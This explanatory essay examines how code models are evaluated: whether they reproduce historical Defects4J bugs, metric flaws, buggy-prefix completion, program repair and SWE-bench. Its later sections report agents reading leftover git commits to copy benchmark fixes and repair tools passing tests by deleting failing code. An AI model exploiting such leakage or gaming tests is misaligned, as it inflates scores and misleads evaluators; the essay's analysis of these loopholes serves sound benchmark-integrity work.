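The two measures overlap, which limits what averaging them adds. Any character that the edits leave unchanged also belongs to a common subsequence, so the edit half of the score can never be higher than the subsequence half. The two halves are equal in all the examples above. They differ mainly when text has moved, for instance when a model swaps two arguments, and then the edit half is usually lower.

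### The five categories and the lines they miss

Guo and colleagues used the two scores to sort completions into categories, with 0.4 as the threshold below which they considered two lines completely dissimilar. They chose that value after a preliminary analysis. If *B* is the score against the bug and *F* the score against the fix, the rules in the paper are these:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
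| Bug-identical | *B* = 1 |
| Correct-identical | *F* = 1 |
| Bug-close | *B* > *F*, *F* ≥ 0.4 and *B* ≠ 1 |
| Correct-close | *F* > *B*, *B* ≥ 0.4 and *F* ≠ 1 |
| Non-compliant | *B* < 0.4 and *F* < 0.4 |

Both `p2.getIterator(null)` and the version with `AffineTransform` are therefore correct-close. The study counts both correct-close lines and exact matches as correct completions, so its total may include lines that can't compile.

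The rules give a tie no category unless both scores are below 0.4, because each of the "close" rules requires one score to be higher than the other. The line `iterator2 = null;`, for example, is a tie with no category. Ties are quite likely when the bug and the fix differ by a single character, because the two scores will often be equal if a model writes something else at that point.

A line can also be above the threshold for one version and below it for the other. Suppose a method should return an angle in degrees, but the buggy version forgets to convert it:

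```
return a;                     (bug)
return Math.toDegrees(a);     (fix)
return Math.toRadians(a);     (the model's line)
```

The model's line has 25 characters and scores 19/25, or 0.76, against the fix and 9/25, or 0.36, against the much shorter bug. It is clearly closer to the fix, but it is neither correct-close, which requires both scores to be at least 0.4, nor non-compliant, which requires both to be below 0.4. The threshold was probably meant for the higher score, which would make this line correct-close even though it converts the angle in the wrong direction.

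For six of the seven models in the main experiment, the counts on bug-prone lines add up to 546. Either every line could be classified, which seems unlikely, or the software followed a rule that isn't in the paper. The counts for the seventh, an open model called StarCoder2, add up to 543, which could mean that three lines went unclassified or could be a misprint. A reader could check the published code to see how the program handles lines it can't classify.

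### Comparing the score with human judgement

To test the score, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to sort completions by hand. Some were graduate students in computing subjects and others were professional developers with more than three years' experience. Each received 30 samples at random from a pool of 216, from which the researchers had removed exact matches. For each sample, a volunteer saw the buggy line, the corrected line and the model's line, and decided whether the model's line was correct-close, bug-close or non-compliant. The researchers then compared the 300 answers with the categories from their own score, from CodeBERT score and from CodeBLEU:

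| Category | Judgements | Agreement with the new score | With CodeBERT score | With CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-close | 103 | 76 | 65 | 73 |
| Bug-close | 41 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Non-compliant | 156 | 137 | 130 | 79 |
| All | 300 | 251 | 235 | 183 |

The new score matched the volunteers' judgements in 83.7 percent of cases, somewhat more often than CodeBERT score and far more often than CodeBLEU. It did worst on correct-close, where it matched 76 of 103 judgements (73.8 percent).

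The numbers in the second column are the same for all three measures, so they must be the volunteers' answers. The bug-close percentages are therefore the share of lines the volunteers called bug-close that the score also labeled bug-close. They don't measure how many of the score's bug-close labels matched the volunteers', and the study's count of buggy completions depends on that. The score's labels differed from the volunteers' on 27 correct-close lines and 19 non-compliant ones. Depending on how many of these 46 lines the score labeled bug-close, between 45 percent (38 of 84) and 100 percent of its bug-close labels matched the volunteers'. The paper doesn't give the figures needed to narrow this range. For correct-close labels, the range is 78 to 100 percent.

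The volunteers made 300 judgements on at most 216 samples, so some samples must have gone to more than one volunteer. The researchers don't report how often volunteers agreed with each other, which makes it hard to tell whether 83.7 percent is close to the best any measure could achieve.

The volunteers saw both versions and judged which one the model's line resembled. Their answers support using the score to measure resemblance. They also give some support to the 0.4 threshold, since the score agreed with the volunteers on 137 of the 156 lines they considered unlike either version. Their answers are much weaker evidence that a correct-close line would work, because nobody compiled or ran the lines, and a volunteer could reasonably have put `p2.getIterator(null)` in correct-close too.

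## How often models reproduced the historical bug

Guo and colleagues tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024 on the 546 tasks from Defects4J. Three of the models came from OpenAI, and the other four were CodeLlama from Meta, Gemma from Google, StarCoder2 from the BigCode project and CodeGen from Salesforce. The last column gives the share of each model's buggy lines that matched the old bug exactly.

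| Model and year | Correct-identical | Correct-close | Bug-identical | Bug-close | Non-compliant | Exact share of buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 151 | 26 | 152 | 32 | 185 | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | 125 | 101 | 91 | 87 | 142 | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 67 | 107 | 59 | 95 | 218 | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B, 2023 | 57 | 76 | 42 | 105 | 266 | 28.6% |
| Gemma-7B, 2024 | 34 | 88 | 18 | 102 | 304 | 15.0% |
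| StarCoder2-15B, 2024 | 31 | 64 | 27 | 88 | 333 | 23.5% |
| CodeGen-350M, 2022 | 30 | 97 | 26 | 119 | 274 | 17.9% |
| All seven | 495 | 559 | 415 | 628 | 1,722 | 39.8% |

The average model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, counting exact and close matches. These made up about 28 and 27 percent of its completions, and the other 45 percent resembled neither version. Some of those may work and some may contain new bugs, but nobody ran them to check. GPT-3.5 did best, with 226 correct lines to 178 buggy ones, and StarCoder2 did worst, with 95 to 115.

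GPT-4o had unusually few close matches, 58, whereas every other model had at least 152. It matched the buggy or the fixed version exactly in 303 tasks. In a breakdown by type of statement, 426 of its lines are classed as "other", compared with 70 to 88 for each of the other models. Its answers may have had a different form, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

Across all types and models, that breakdown contains 671 correct lines and 583 buggy ones, far fewer than the 1,054 and 1,043 in the main results, and Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. They conclude from it that models do worst on method invocations (lines that call another piece of code), but the evidence is weak, with only 10 correct and 21 buggy lines from all seven models combined. The finding that correct lines outnumber buggy ones for variable declarations (lines that introduce a new name) is better supported, with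 109 correct lines and 40 buggy ones.

### The figure of 44.44 percent

The study's best-known figure is that 44.44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the published counts don't produce that number. Pooling all seven models gives 415 of 1,043, or 39.8 percent. The models' individual percentages have a mean of 36.7 percent and a median of 28.6 percent.

Guo and colleagues don't seem to have released a revised version of the paper, which might have settled the matter. The bibliography dblp lists it only as a 2025 preprint. Researchr's list of conference papers by Zeyu Sun, one of the co-authors, has entries for 2026 but doesn't include this study.

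An error of five or eight points matters less than the variation between models. For GPT-4o, 152 of 184 buggy lines were exact copies, compared with only 18 of 120 for Gemma. Without GPT-4o, the pooled share falls to 30.6 percent, so much of the headline figure comes from one model with unusual output. The share also depends on which lines the similarity score labels as bug-close, because those lines are in the denominator, and the labels may often differ from human judgement.

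The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4o's copying rate, 27.84 percent and 82.61 percent, and describes both as shares of the model's bugs. The first is actually the share of all 546 tasks in which GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug.

### Exact matches and memory

Guo and colleagues treat an exact match as a sign that the model memorized the line. They count exact matches with either the bug or the fix toward a memorization rate, which ranges from about 10 percent for Gemma to 55.5 percent for GPT-4o. The models matched more fixes (495) than bugs (415), so if all these matches came from memory, memorization helped slightly more often than it hurt.

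A model could have produced many of these exact matches without having memorized them. The faulty `iterator2` line in JFreeChart repeats the line above it except for one digit, so a model can write it by copying that line and changing the digit. In the legend method, the code has just fetched a dataset, and the obvious next step is to check whether it exists. Suppose a model that has never seen the file gives the usual form of that check a probability of 90 percent and is equally likely to choose `==` or `!=`. It will then write the historical bug, character for character, 45 percent of the time. Such matches will be more frequent when the line is shorter and more conventional. A stronger model that is better at picking up a project's names and conventions should also produce more exact matches of both kinds, even with no memory of the project.

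A low rate of exact matches doesn't show that a model's training data was free of the bugs. *BloomAPR* (2025), a study of program repair, used a search tool to confirm that StarCoder2's training data contained the Defects4J projects. Yet StarCoder2 matched either version exactly in only 58 of the 546 tasks, about as rarely as Gemma or CodeGen.

GPT-4o may have remembered more than the others, or it may have been better at predicting ordinary code. The Defects4J results alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't compare bugs a model had seen with similar ones it hadn't. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) made such a comparison on other bugs and found that exposure to a bug strongly increased the chance that a model would write it.

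### Attempts to change the balance

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives `p1` a probability of 80 percent and `p2` 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes this to 94 and 6, and a temperature of 1.6 to about 70 and 30. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the two tokens but never makes `p2` more likely than `p1`.

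Guo and colleagues tried sixteen temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Raising the temperature mainly produced more lines that resembled neither the buggy nor the fixed version. The number that resembled one or the other fell from 402 to 178 with GPT-3.5 and from 231 to 12 with StarCoder2. Between 40 and 57 percent of those lines were correct for every model at every temperature. For GPT-3.5, the share was 54 percent at the lowest temperature and 55 percent at the highest.

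Keeping two lines instead of one also made little difference. Averaged over the temperatures, each of the seven models had a correct share between 47 and 55 percent.

Another possibility is to generate several completions and choose the best. The researchers did this in three ways:

- **Voting.** They compared every candidate with all the others, using the same similarity score as before, and chose the one with the highest average.
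- **Asking a model.** They showed the code and the candidates to a language model and asked it to pick one.
- **A trained selector.** They trained CodeT5+, a small code model, on bug fixes from other Java projects to estimate whether a line was faulty, and chose the candidate that it rated safest.

They applied each method to the answers of the seven models at one temperature, and then to one model's answers at different temperatures. The first of these gave the following averages:

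| Method | Correct lines | Share of lines resembling either version |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 166 | 51.0% |
| Asking a model | 149 | 48.9% |
| Trained selector | 114 | 47.5% |

Voting tends to pick the most common answer, so it doesn't help when that answer is the bug. If three of five candidates for the `iterator2` line contain `p1` and the other two differ only in having `p2`, a `p1` line wins. The other two methods could overrule a majority, but they did no better. The trained selector did reach 58 percent at one temperature, with 69 correct lines out of 119, but that was the best of many settings and involved few lines, so it may well be luck. The paper also gives a peak of 57.5 percent for asking GPT-3.5 to choose among its own answers, but its table lists 50.7 percent.

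The newest model in the study was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It produced 76 lines identical to the correct code and 65 identical to the historical bug. Including close matches, it produced 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones, which is slightly better than even but worse than GPT-3.5. More reasoning can help a model detect that an iterator over `p1` already exists, but it can't determine how the rest of the legend method was going to continue.

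That may partly explain why the balance was so stable. None of these variations adds information about the code below the cut, so we would expect a nearly even split in tasks where the code above fits both versions. Without a count of such tasks, we can't tell how much of the result they explain. The models did better on normal lines, but that comparison depends on how the researchers chose those lines.

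### When the bug is already in the code

In these tasks the model had to avoid writing the bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead put the bug in the code they gave the model, along with a description of what the program should do. The model had to finish the program so that it passed the tests.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, given a list of deposits and withdrawals. The altered program begins roughly like this:

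```
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op
```

The original program has `+=` in the last line, where this version subtracts. The obvious completion, returning "true" if `balance < 0`, therefore gives the wrong answer for two deposits of 1 and 2. The model can still make the program correct by checking for `balance > 0`, since every sign is reversed. Dinh and colleagues therefore call this a "potential bug", which becomes a real one only if the rest of the program doesn't allow for it.

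They built two datasets in Python. Buggy-HumanEval has 1,896 tasks based on HumanEval, a set of short hand-written programming problems. For each task, they reversed one operator in a correct solution, as in the example, and cut the program off somewhere after the change. Buggy-FixEval uses real mistakes from programming contests, much as ConDefects does. They took a rejected and an accepted program by the same person, cut both in half and kept pairs whose first halves differed by no more than 20 characters. They then checked by hand that the differences mattered.

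For each task they drew 100 completions from each model and counted how many passed all the tests. The measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single completion passes. If 3 of the 100 pass, it is 3 percent. They averaged first within each programming problem and then across problems, so that a problem with many altered versions wouldn't dominate. The models were two sizes each of CodeGen and InCoder, both from 2022:

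| Model | HumanEval, correct start | Buggy start | No start | FixEval, correct start | Buggy start | No start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 24.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

Every model did worse when given a buggy partial solution than when the researchers removed it and left only the description and either the function's header or the lines that read the input. A programmer who distrusted the partial solution could have discarded it and done at least as well as without it.

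Dinh and colleagues examined CodeGen-2B's failures and found that in 90 percent of the tasks, its usual completions were the same for the buggy start as for the correct one. In other cases, it changed its completion but still failed to work around the bug.

The drop is as large as it is partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The dataset includes a buggy start only if adding the rest of the correct solution produced a program that failed a test, so a model that continued in the standard way would usually fail. The results show that these models seldom adapted to a mistake. They don't show how often an ordinary mistake in unfinished code would ruin the completion, because the dataset leaves out mistakes that do no harm.

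On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B's pass rate rose from 3.1 to 24.9 percent when another model first rewrote the most suspicious line, and to 23.6 percent when a repair model corrected the finished program. But the repair model also changed programs that had begun without a bug, lowering their pass rate from 54.9 to 27.7 percent. On the contest programs, removing the partial code worked better for CodeGen-2B than either method.

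The two kinds of failure could compound each other in an editor. If a programmer accepts the `p1` line, it becomes part of the prompt for the next suggestion, and a model that behaves like CodeGen-2B would write the usual comparison loop below it.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the line-completion experiment on the models of 2026, so the rates above describe systems that are between nearly two and four years old. On related tasks, *BloomAPR*, since extended to GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Coder, found that these models could rebuild whole Defects4J functions from a fragment and explain the bug without internet access. Their reconstructions were often more complete than those of GPT-3.5 and an older Llama model. Even so, in all twelve setups tested, models produced a repair that passed the tests far more often than they reproduced the developers' own fix. Newer models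 may therefore know more about these bugs than the ones in the completion study, but these results don't show that they would write the old mistake more often.

Bugs in the given code seem to lower pass rates less in recent tests. *Coding in a Bubble* (2026) had models adapt existing code to a new setting where parts of it no longer worked, for example because a name or a dependency was different. GPT-4o passed 53.2 percent of the tasks when given the faulty code and 68.7 percent when it wrote the missing part from scratch. Across the models, the faulty code reduced the pass rate by an average of 23 percent in relative terms. The reduction was far larger for CodeGen and InCoder in the older study, but the tasks are different enough that better models may be only part of the reason.

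## Tasks scored by running tests, and answers left in view

Judging code by its text can rank a line that doesn't compile above one that works, as in the JFreeChart example. Researchers can avoid this by putting the model's code back into the program and running the project's tests, as long as the task leaves them with a complete program.

### Filling a gap and rewriting a function

*Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Xia, Wei and Zhang, 2022) builds tasks of this kind from Defects4J and some smaller collections. In the whole-function task, a model receives the buggy function and writes a corrected version without being told which line is wrong. The prompt opens with two examples of a buggy function and its fix, one of them from the same project, because a model trained only to continue text needs a pattern to follow. In the infilling task, a marker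 replaces the faulty block, and the model writes new code that fits the code on both sides.

For bugs with a one-line fix, they also tried giving the model only the part of the function above that line. They call all of this program repair, but a model that fills a gap never sees the faulty code. The version that shows only the code above the line is close to the completion task that Guo and colleagues later used, except that it is scored by running tests.

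The researchers let each of nine models make 200 attempts per bug, discarded the attempts that didn't compile, and ran the tests on the rest. They then read the patches that passed and counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developers' fix. The strongest model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. These are its results on the 391 bugs they took from version 1.2 of Defects4J, in which 255 fixes stay within one function:

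| Task given to Codex | Bugs | Some attempt passed all tests | Some attempt was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole function | 255 | 102 | 63 |
| Infilling | 154 | 77 | 62 |
| One line, code above only | 80 | 37 | 32 |
| One line, code above and below | 80 | 47 | 39 |

Codex repaired 40 percent of the bugs in one set by infilling and 25 percent of those in another by rewriting the whole function. (The paper gives 28 percent for the second figure, apparently because it divides by 225 instead of the 255 in its table.) The two sets are not equally hard, because the whole-function set includes about a hundred bugs whose fixes change separate places in the function, and the infilling set leaves these out.

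The last two rows are relevant to the even split between correct and buggy lines in the completion study, because the models in that study weren't given the code below the cut. Adding that code raised Codex's total from 32 to 39, and from 26 to 31 on 78 one-line bugs from newer projects. It also prevented many syntax errors. A model given only the code above the cut may open an `if` block with a brace that the rest of the function never closes. This could happen in JFreeChart's legend method if a model wrote the older arrangement.

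The gain would probably be larger if each model had only one attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten attempts and 87 percent in 200. A model that is about as likely to write `==` as `!=` in the legend method will produce both many times in 200 attempts, and running the tests will show which one works. An editor that suggests one line makes only one attempt, so these totals aren't comparable with the rates of Guo and colleagues.

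Later work favoured having the model rewrite whole functions. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair*, argue that infilling makes poor use of models such as GPT-4, which learn to continue text and rarely see examples of filled gaps in training. They gave GPT-4 the buggy function with its documentation, the failing tests and the error messages, and asked it to rewrite the whole function. With ten attempts per bug, it correctly repaired 180 of 437 bugs from Defects4J, 10 percent more than the best earlier method, even though that method was given the fault's exact location.

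An infilling task gives the model a large part of the answer, because the gap shows where the developers made their fix. Somebody who has just received a bug report doesn't know that location. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. Repair rates fell drastically when the models had to rely on fault-localization software that couldn't reliably identify the buggy function.

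### Changing a repository to resolve an issue

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave models the whole project and left them to find the code to change. The researchers started with 93,139 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept and merge) from twelve popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and changed the project's tests.

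They then installed each project as it was before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them without and then with the rest of the change. They kept only tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, and removed any whose tests called a function or class that the pull request had introduced, because the issue usually doesn't give the name and nobody could be expected to guess it. The final collection has 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites. The starting code is the project's real earlier state, not a reconstruction as in Defects4J, and the accepted solution may include changes unrelated to the issue.

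The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The accepted solution changes 33 lines on average. A model submits a patch, which the evaluation software applies. The software then runs the tests that failed before the accepted solution, plus others (a median of 51 per task) that check whether existing features still work.

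| Task | What the model receives | What the researchers withhold | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling | A function with a gap where the fault was | The faulty code, the fix and the tests | The tests pass and a person finds the patch equivalent to the fix |
| Whole function | The buggy function and two worked examples | The location of the fault, the fix and the tests | The same |
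| SWE-bench | The issue and the project's code before the fix | The fix and the tests that came with it | The tests pass |

The models of 2023 couldn't read a whole project, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue and put them in the prompt. Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues. Agents now search the project and run its code themselves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI later examined for contamination. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best SWE-bench Verified score on the official leaderboard had reached 76.8 percent by the end of April 2026.

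### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers in program repair call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, and correct if it fixes the bug. Suppose JFreeChart's tests compared a triangle only with a star and with a copy of itself. A patch that treated outlines as equal whenever they had the same number of segments would pass both tests. It would be plausible but incorrect, because it would treat a square and any other four-sided shape as equal.

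When Codex rewrote whole functions, it produced a patch that passed the tests for 102 bugs but a correct one for only 63. For the other 39 bugs, or 38 percent, every patch that passed the tests was wrong. On the newer Defects4J bugs, the figures were 93 and 49, so 47 percent had only wrong patches. With infilling, which changes only the faulty block, these shares were lower, at 19 and 34 percent, perhaps because there are fewer opportunities to break something the tests don't check.

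Older repair tools, which edited code by fixed rules or random search, did much worse. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), these tools produced patches that passed the tests for 47 of 224 Defects4J bugs, but correctly repaired only nine. Some of the tools could pass a test by deleting the code that made it fail.

Someone has to read a patch to decide whether it is correct, which is impractical for large experiments like that of Campos and colleagues, who generated about 195,000 patches. They describe two quicker alternatives, checking whether a patch has the same text as the developers' fix or whether it compiles to the same program. Comparing the text would miss many correct patches. The nine models that Xia and colleagues tested together repaired 109 of the 255 single-function bugs, and for 93 of these they produced at least one correct patch that differed from the developers'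 version.

SWE-bench counts every patch that passes a task's tests as a success. In one task, either of two inputs, *x* and *y*, may have missing values. A model's patch passed all the original tests, but the patched code stopped with an error when only *x* had a missing value, because none of those tests covered that case.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid project maintainers to review patches from five models, along with the original human solutions. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean the patch is incorrect. The human solutions provide a baseline for how often maintainers reject code the project had already accepted.

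Tests can be too strict as well. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and examined the 243 failures among the 900 attempts. They found that the tests sometimes rejected a correct patch over a superficial difference or a requirement that the issue didn't mention. A pass rate can therefore be too high or too low, and knowing the size of one error doesn't help estimate the other.

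### Tests written after the bug report

Choosing bugs from after a model's training cutoff keeps the answers out of its training data, but it doesn't help if the task itself contains the answer. The completion tasks of Guo and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, though any comments left over from the fix could still reveal the answer.

In Defects4J, the tests can reveal the answer. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, traced the history of 1,655 triggering tests for 809 bugs, covering every project except JFreeChart, whose history isn't in Git. Developers wrote 55 percent of the tests after the bug was reported, and changed another 22 percent between the report and the end of the repair. For example, a user reported bug 144 in Commons CLI, a library for reading command-line options, in August 2007. Developers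 added its test, `BugCLI144Test`, in July 2008, in the same commit as the fix.

This is normal practice, since a project with a failing test for a bug would usually have noticed the bug already. But the person who writes such a test knows the cause and often the solution. Kabadi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *The Future Can't Help Fix The Past*, call these future tests and give an example from Commons Math. The method `linearCombination` multiplies the matching elements of two lists and adds up the products. The fix for bug 3 adds a special case for lists with a single element:

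```
if (len == 1) {
    return a[0] * b[0];
}
```

The developers submitted this test with it:

```
Assert.assertEquals(a[0] * b[0],
    MathArrays.linearCombination(a, b), 0d);
```

The test calls only the faulty method, and it contains the expression that the fix returns. A model given the test in its prompt can find the right method and copy half of the solution.

Kabadi and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 381 of 395 Defects4J bugs, or 96 percent, had future tests. In *Back to the Future!* (2023), the preprint of the study by Rafi and colleagues, about 150 of 809 bugs had a triggering test that already existed and didn't change, so at least 81 percent were affected. A bug can have both old and new triggering tests, which may explain part of the difference. The two counts also cover different releases of Defects4J.

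Whether this distorts a result depends on how the researchers use the tests. Xia and colleagues ran them only to check finished patches, and a late test works for that. Xu and colleagues put the failing tests in the prompt. Campos and colleagues added error messages from failing tests, and every model did better with them. Some of that improvement may depend on information that didn't exist when the bug report arrived.

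Rafi and colleagues measured the effect of future tests on fault localization. They applied the Ochiai formula to the version in Defects4J and to the project as it stood just before the bug report. Among 118 bugs whose tests had changed, the formula ranked a faulty statement first for 49 in the Defects4J version but for only three in the older one. That count also fell from ten to two among 105 bugs whose tests had not changed, so something besides the changed tests must make the older versions harder, perhaps unrelated test failures.

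A comparison within the Defects4J version avoids this problem. The formula ranked a faulty statement first for 42 percent of the bugs with changed tests and 10 percent of those with unchanged tests. This fits the idea that late tests point to the fault, but the two groups also come from different projects. For example, Mockito accounts for more than a quarter of the bugs with unchanged tests and hardly any of those with changed tests.

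One remedy is to sort the tests by date. *iFixR* (2019), which describes a repair tool that works from bug reports, separates the tests that existed when the bug was reported from those added later. The split had to be done by hand for each report, and it often leaves no failing test. Kabadi and colleagues report that when researchers dropped the later tests from Defects4J, various repair tools could correctly fix fewer than six bugs.

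Kabadi and colleagues instead collected bugs caught by tests that were written before the bug appeared. Many projects rerun their tests automatically after every change, a practice called continuous integration, and sometimes a test that used to pass starts to fail. Gathering 102 such bugs from 40 Java projects took about 900 hours of work. Five older repair tools patched an average of 2.16 percent of them, compared with 16.96 percent for four tools on Defects4J.

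That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On their own bugs, Kabadi and colleagues count a patch as a success if two reviewers judged it correct. Their Defects4J figures come from earlier papers. One tool is credited with fixing 59 of 224 bugs, far more than the nine correct repairs reported in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, so these figures seem to include patches that only passed the tests.

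SWE-bench solves this more simply by not giving the model the triggering tests. They all came with the pull request that resolved the issue, so nearly all of them were written after the issue was reported.

### Fixes in the text of the issue

The issue itself can contain the solution. If a user had written that the second `p1` in JFreeChart's method should be `p2`, a model would only have to copy the correction. Jimenez and colleagues partly anticipated this. They left out comments posted after work on the pull request had begun, and stored earlier comments from the pull request as "hints", which they didn't use in their experiments. But people who report bugs in programming libraries are often programmers, and some include a fix in the first message.

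SWE-agent is a program that lets a model search and edit a repository. A manual check of the issues that GPT-4 resolved with it found the solution in the issue report or its comments for 32.67 percent of the successful patches. The share among all 2,294 tasks may well be lower, because an issue that includes the answer is more likely to be solved. The 32.67 percent also counts solutions found in the comments, which not every experiment gives to the model.

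To remove these tasks, someone has to read the issues. Software engineers read them for SWE-bench Verified, but they were checking that each issue gave a programmer enough information to solve it. An issue that contains the complete fix meets that standard. A suggested fix can also mislead a model if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that current models often failed tasks because they held on to a user's speculation about the cause.

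### Later commits left in the repository

An agent that can run commands may find the fix in the project's history. To set up a SWE-bench task, the software copies the project's repository and switches to the commit from just before the pull request. This changes the files in the working folder, but the copy still contains every later commit, including the fix. `git log` can list these commits, and `git show` prints the changes in any of them.

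None of this mattered in the original experiments, where the models received text and couldn't run commands. In 2025, the code that SWE-bench's maintainers were using to remove later history turned out to be insufficient, and they corrected it. They said the problem had gone unnoticed partly because it seemed to affect only more recent models.

It then turned up in related collections. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the case of SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 tasks in which the setup code cleaned the history of Python projects but not of projects in other languages. It had removed the link to the original repository, and the later commits were still in the local copy. An agent could take the number of a pull request from the task description and search for it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) covers SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks whose public version had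 the same fault. Both studies ran the same models before and after removing the later commits:

| Collection | Model | Drop in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |

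None of the eight models tested on SWE-bench Multilingual scored higher after the cleanup. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 used `git show` to open the commit with the fix in 4.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 5.3 percent. GPT-5.4's score fell only half as much as Opus 4.6's, presumably because it could solve many of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its use of `git show` accounts for. It may have found some fixes with other commands, and scores also vary somewhat from run to run.

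The effect depends heavily on whether a model tends to read the commit history. When instructed to inspect it, two Qwen models gained 17 and 21 percent from the leftover commits. Two models of equal ability could therefore get different scores because one tends to read the history before editing.

That tendency is sensible. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security flaw. The task text suggested that an earlier change had reintroduced an old problem, so the agent searched the history for the issue's number, found the original fix and used it. Its patch stopped the sample attack and passed the developers' test. A programmer would have done the same, and the study attributes the problem to the setup rather than the agent.

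The remedies differ in how much history they remove. SWE-bench Pro deleted only the later commits, so an agent could still look up when and why somebody had written a line. The vulnerability study replaced the whole history with a single commit, because even an older commit to a different file can contain the answer. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does the same in its own tests and restores the history only for scoring. Removing the whole history closes more loopholes, but it also takes away information that programmers legitimately use, and a lower score afterwards may partly reflect that loss.

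Even after the repository is cleaned, an agent with internet access could look up the fix, which is usually public. Cursor therefore blocks network access except to approved sites that supply the packages a program needs to run. An agent could still get the fix from those sites if they let it download a later release of the same project.

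## Which bugs are kept and what they are compared with

Even if a task doesn't reveal its answer, its results can mislead if the bugs in it are unusual. Most bugs in Defects4J are there because someone noticed and reported them, mentioned the report in the commit with the fix, and wrote a test that triggers them. Guo and colleagues also required the fix to change an existing line. Each step excludes some bugs, which may differ from the ones that are kept.

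### From all bugs to usable ones

Nobody can measure how many bugs go unnoticed, because the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* A crash is presumably more likely to be noticed than a slightly wrong result.

Missing links between reports and commits are easier to count. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) searched the commit messages of several projects for the numbers of bugs marked as fixed. They checked 1,500 unlinked messages by hand and found only six links that their search had missed. Programmers had therefore never written down most of the other missing links.

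| Project | Fixed bugs | Linked to a commit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% |
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 343 | 31% |

Bird and colleagues found that programmers linked serious bugs less often than minor ones, though they had expected programmers to take more care with serious bugs. In the Apache web server, 63 percent of the minor bugs had a link, compared with 15 percent of the "blocker" bugs, which stop people from using a function at all. Eclipse and Gnome showed the same tendency, and AspectJ showed no clear difference. The people who closed the linked bugs in Eclipse were also more experienced, with a median of 457 earlier fixes, against 188 for all fixed bugs.

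None of these projects is in Defects4J, but its scripts mostly rely on the same kind of link, so it may well contain too few serious bugs. We don't know whether models repeat serious bugs more often than minor ones, so this shortage could raise or lower the copying rate.

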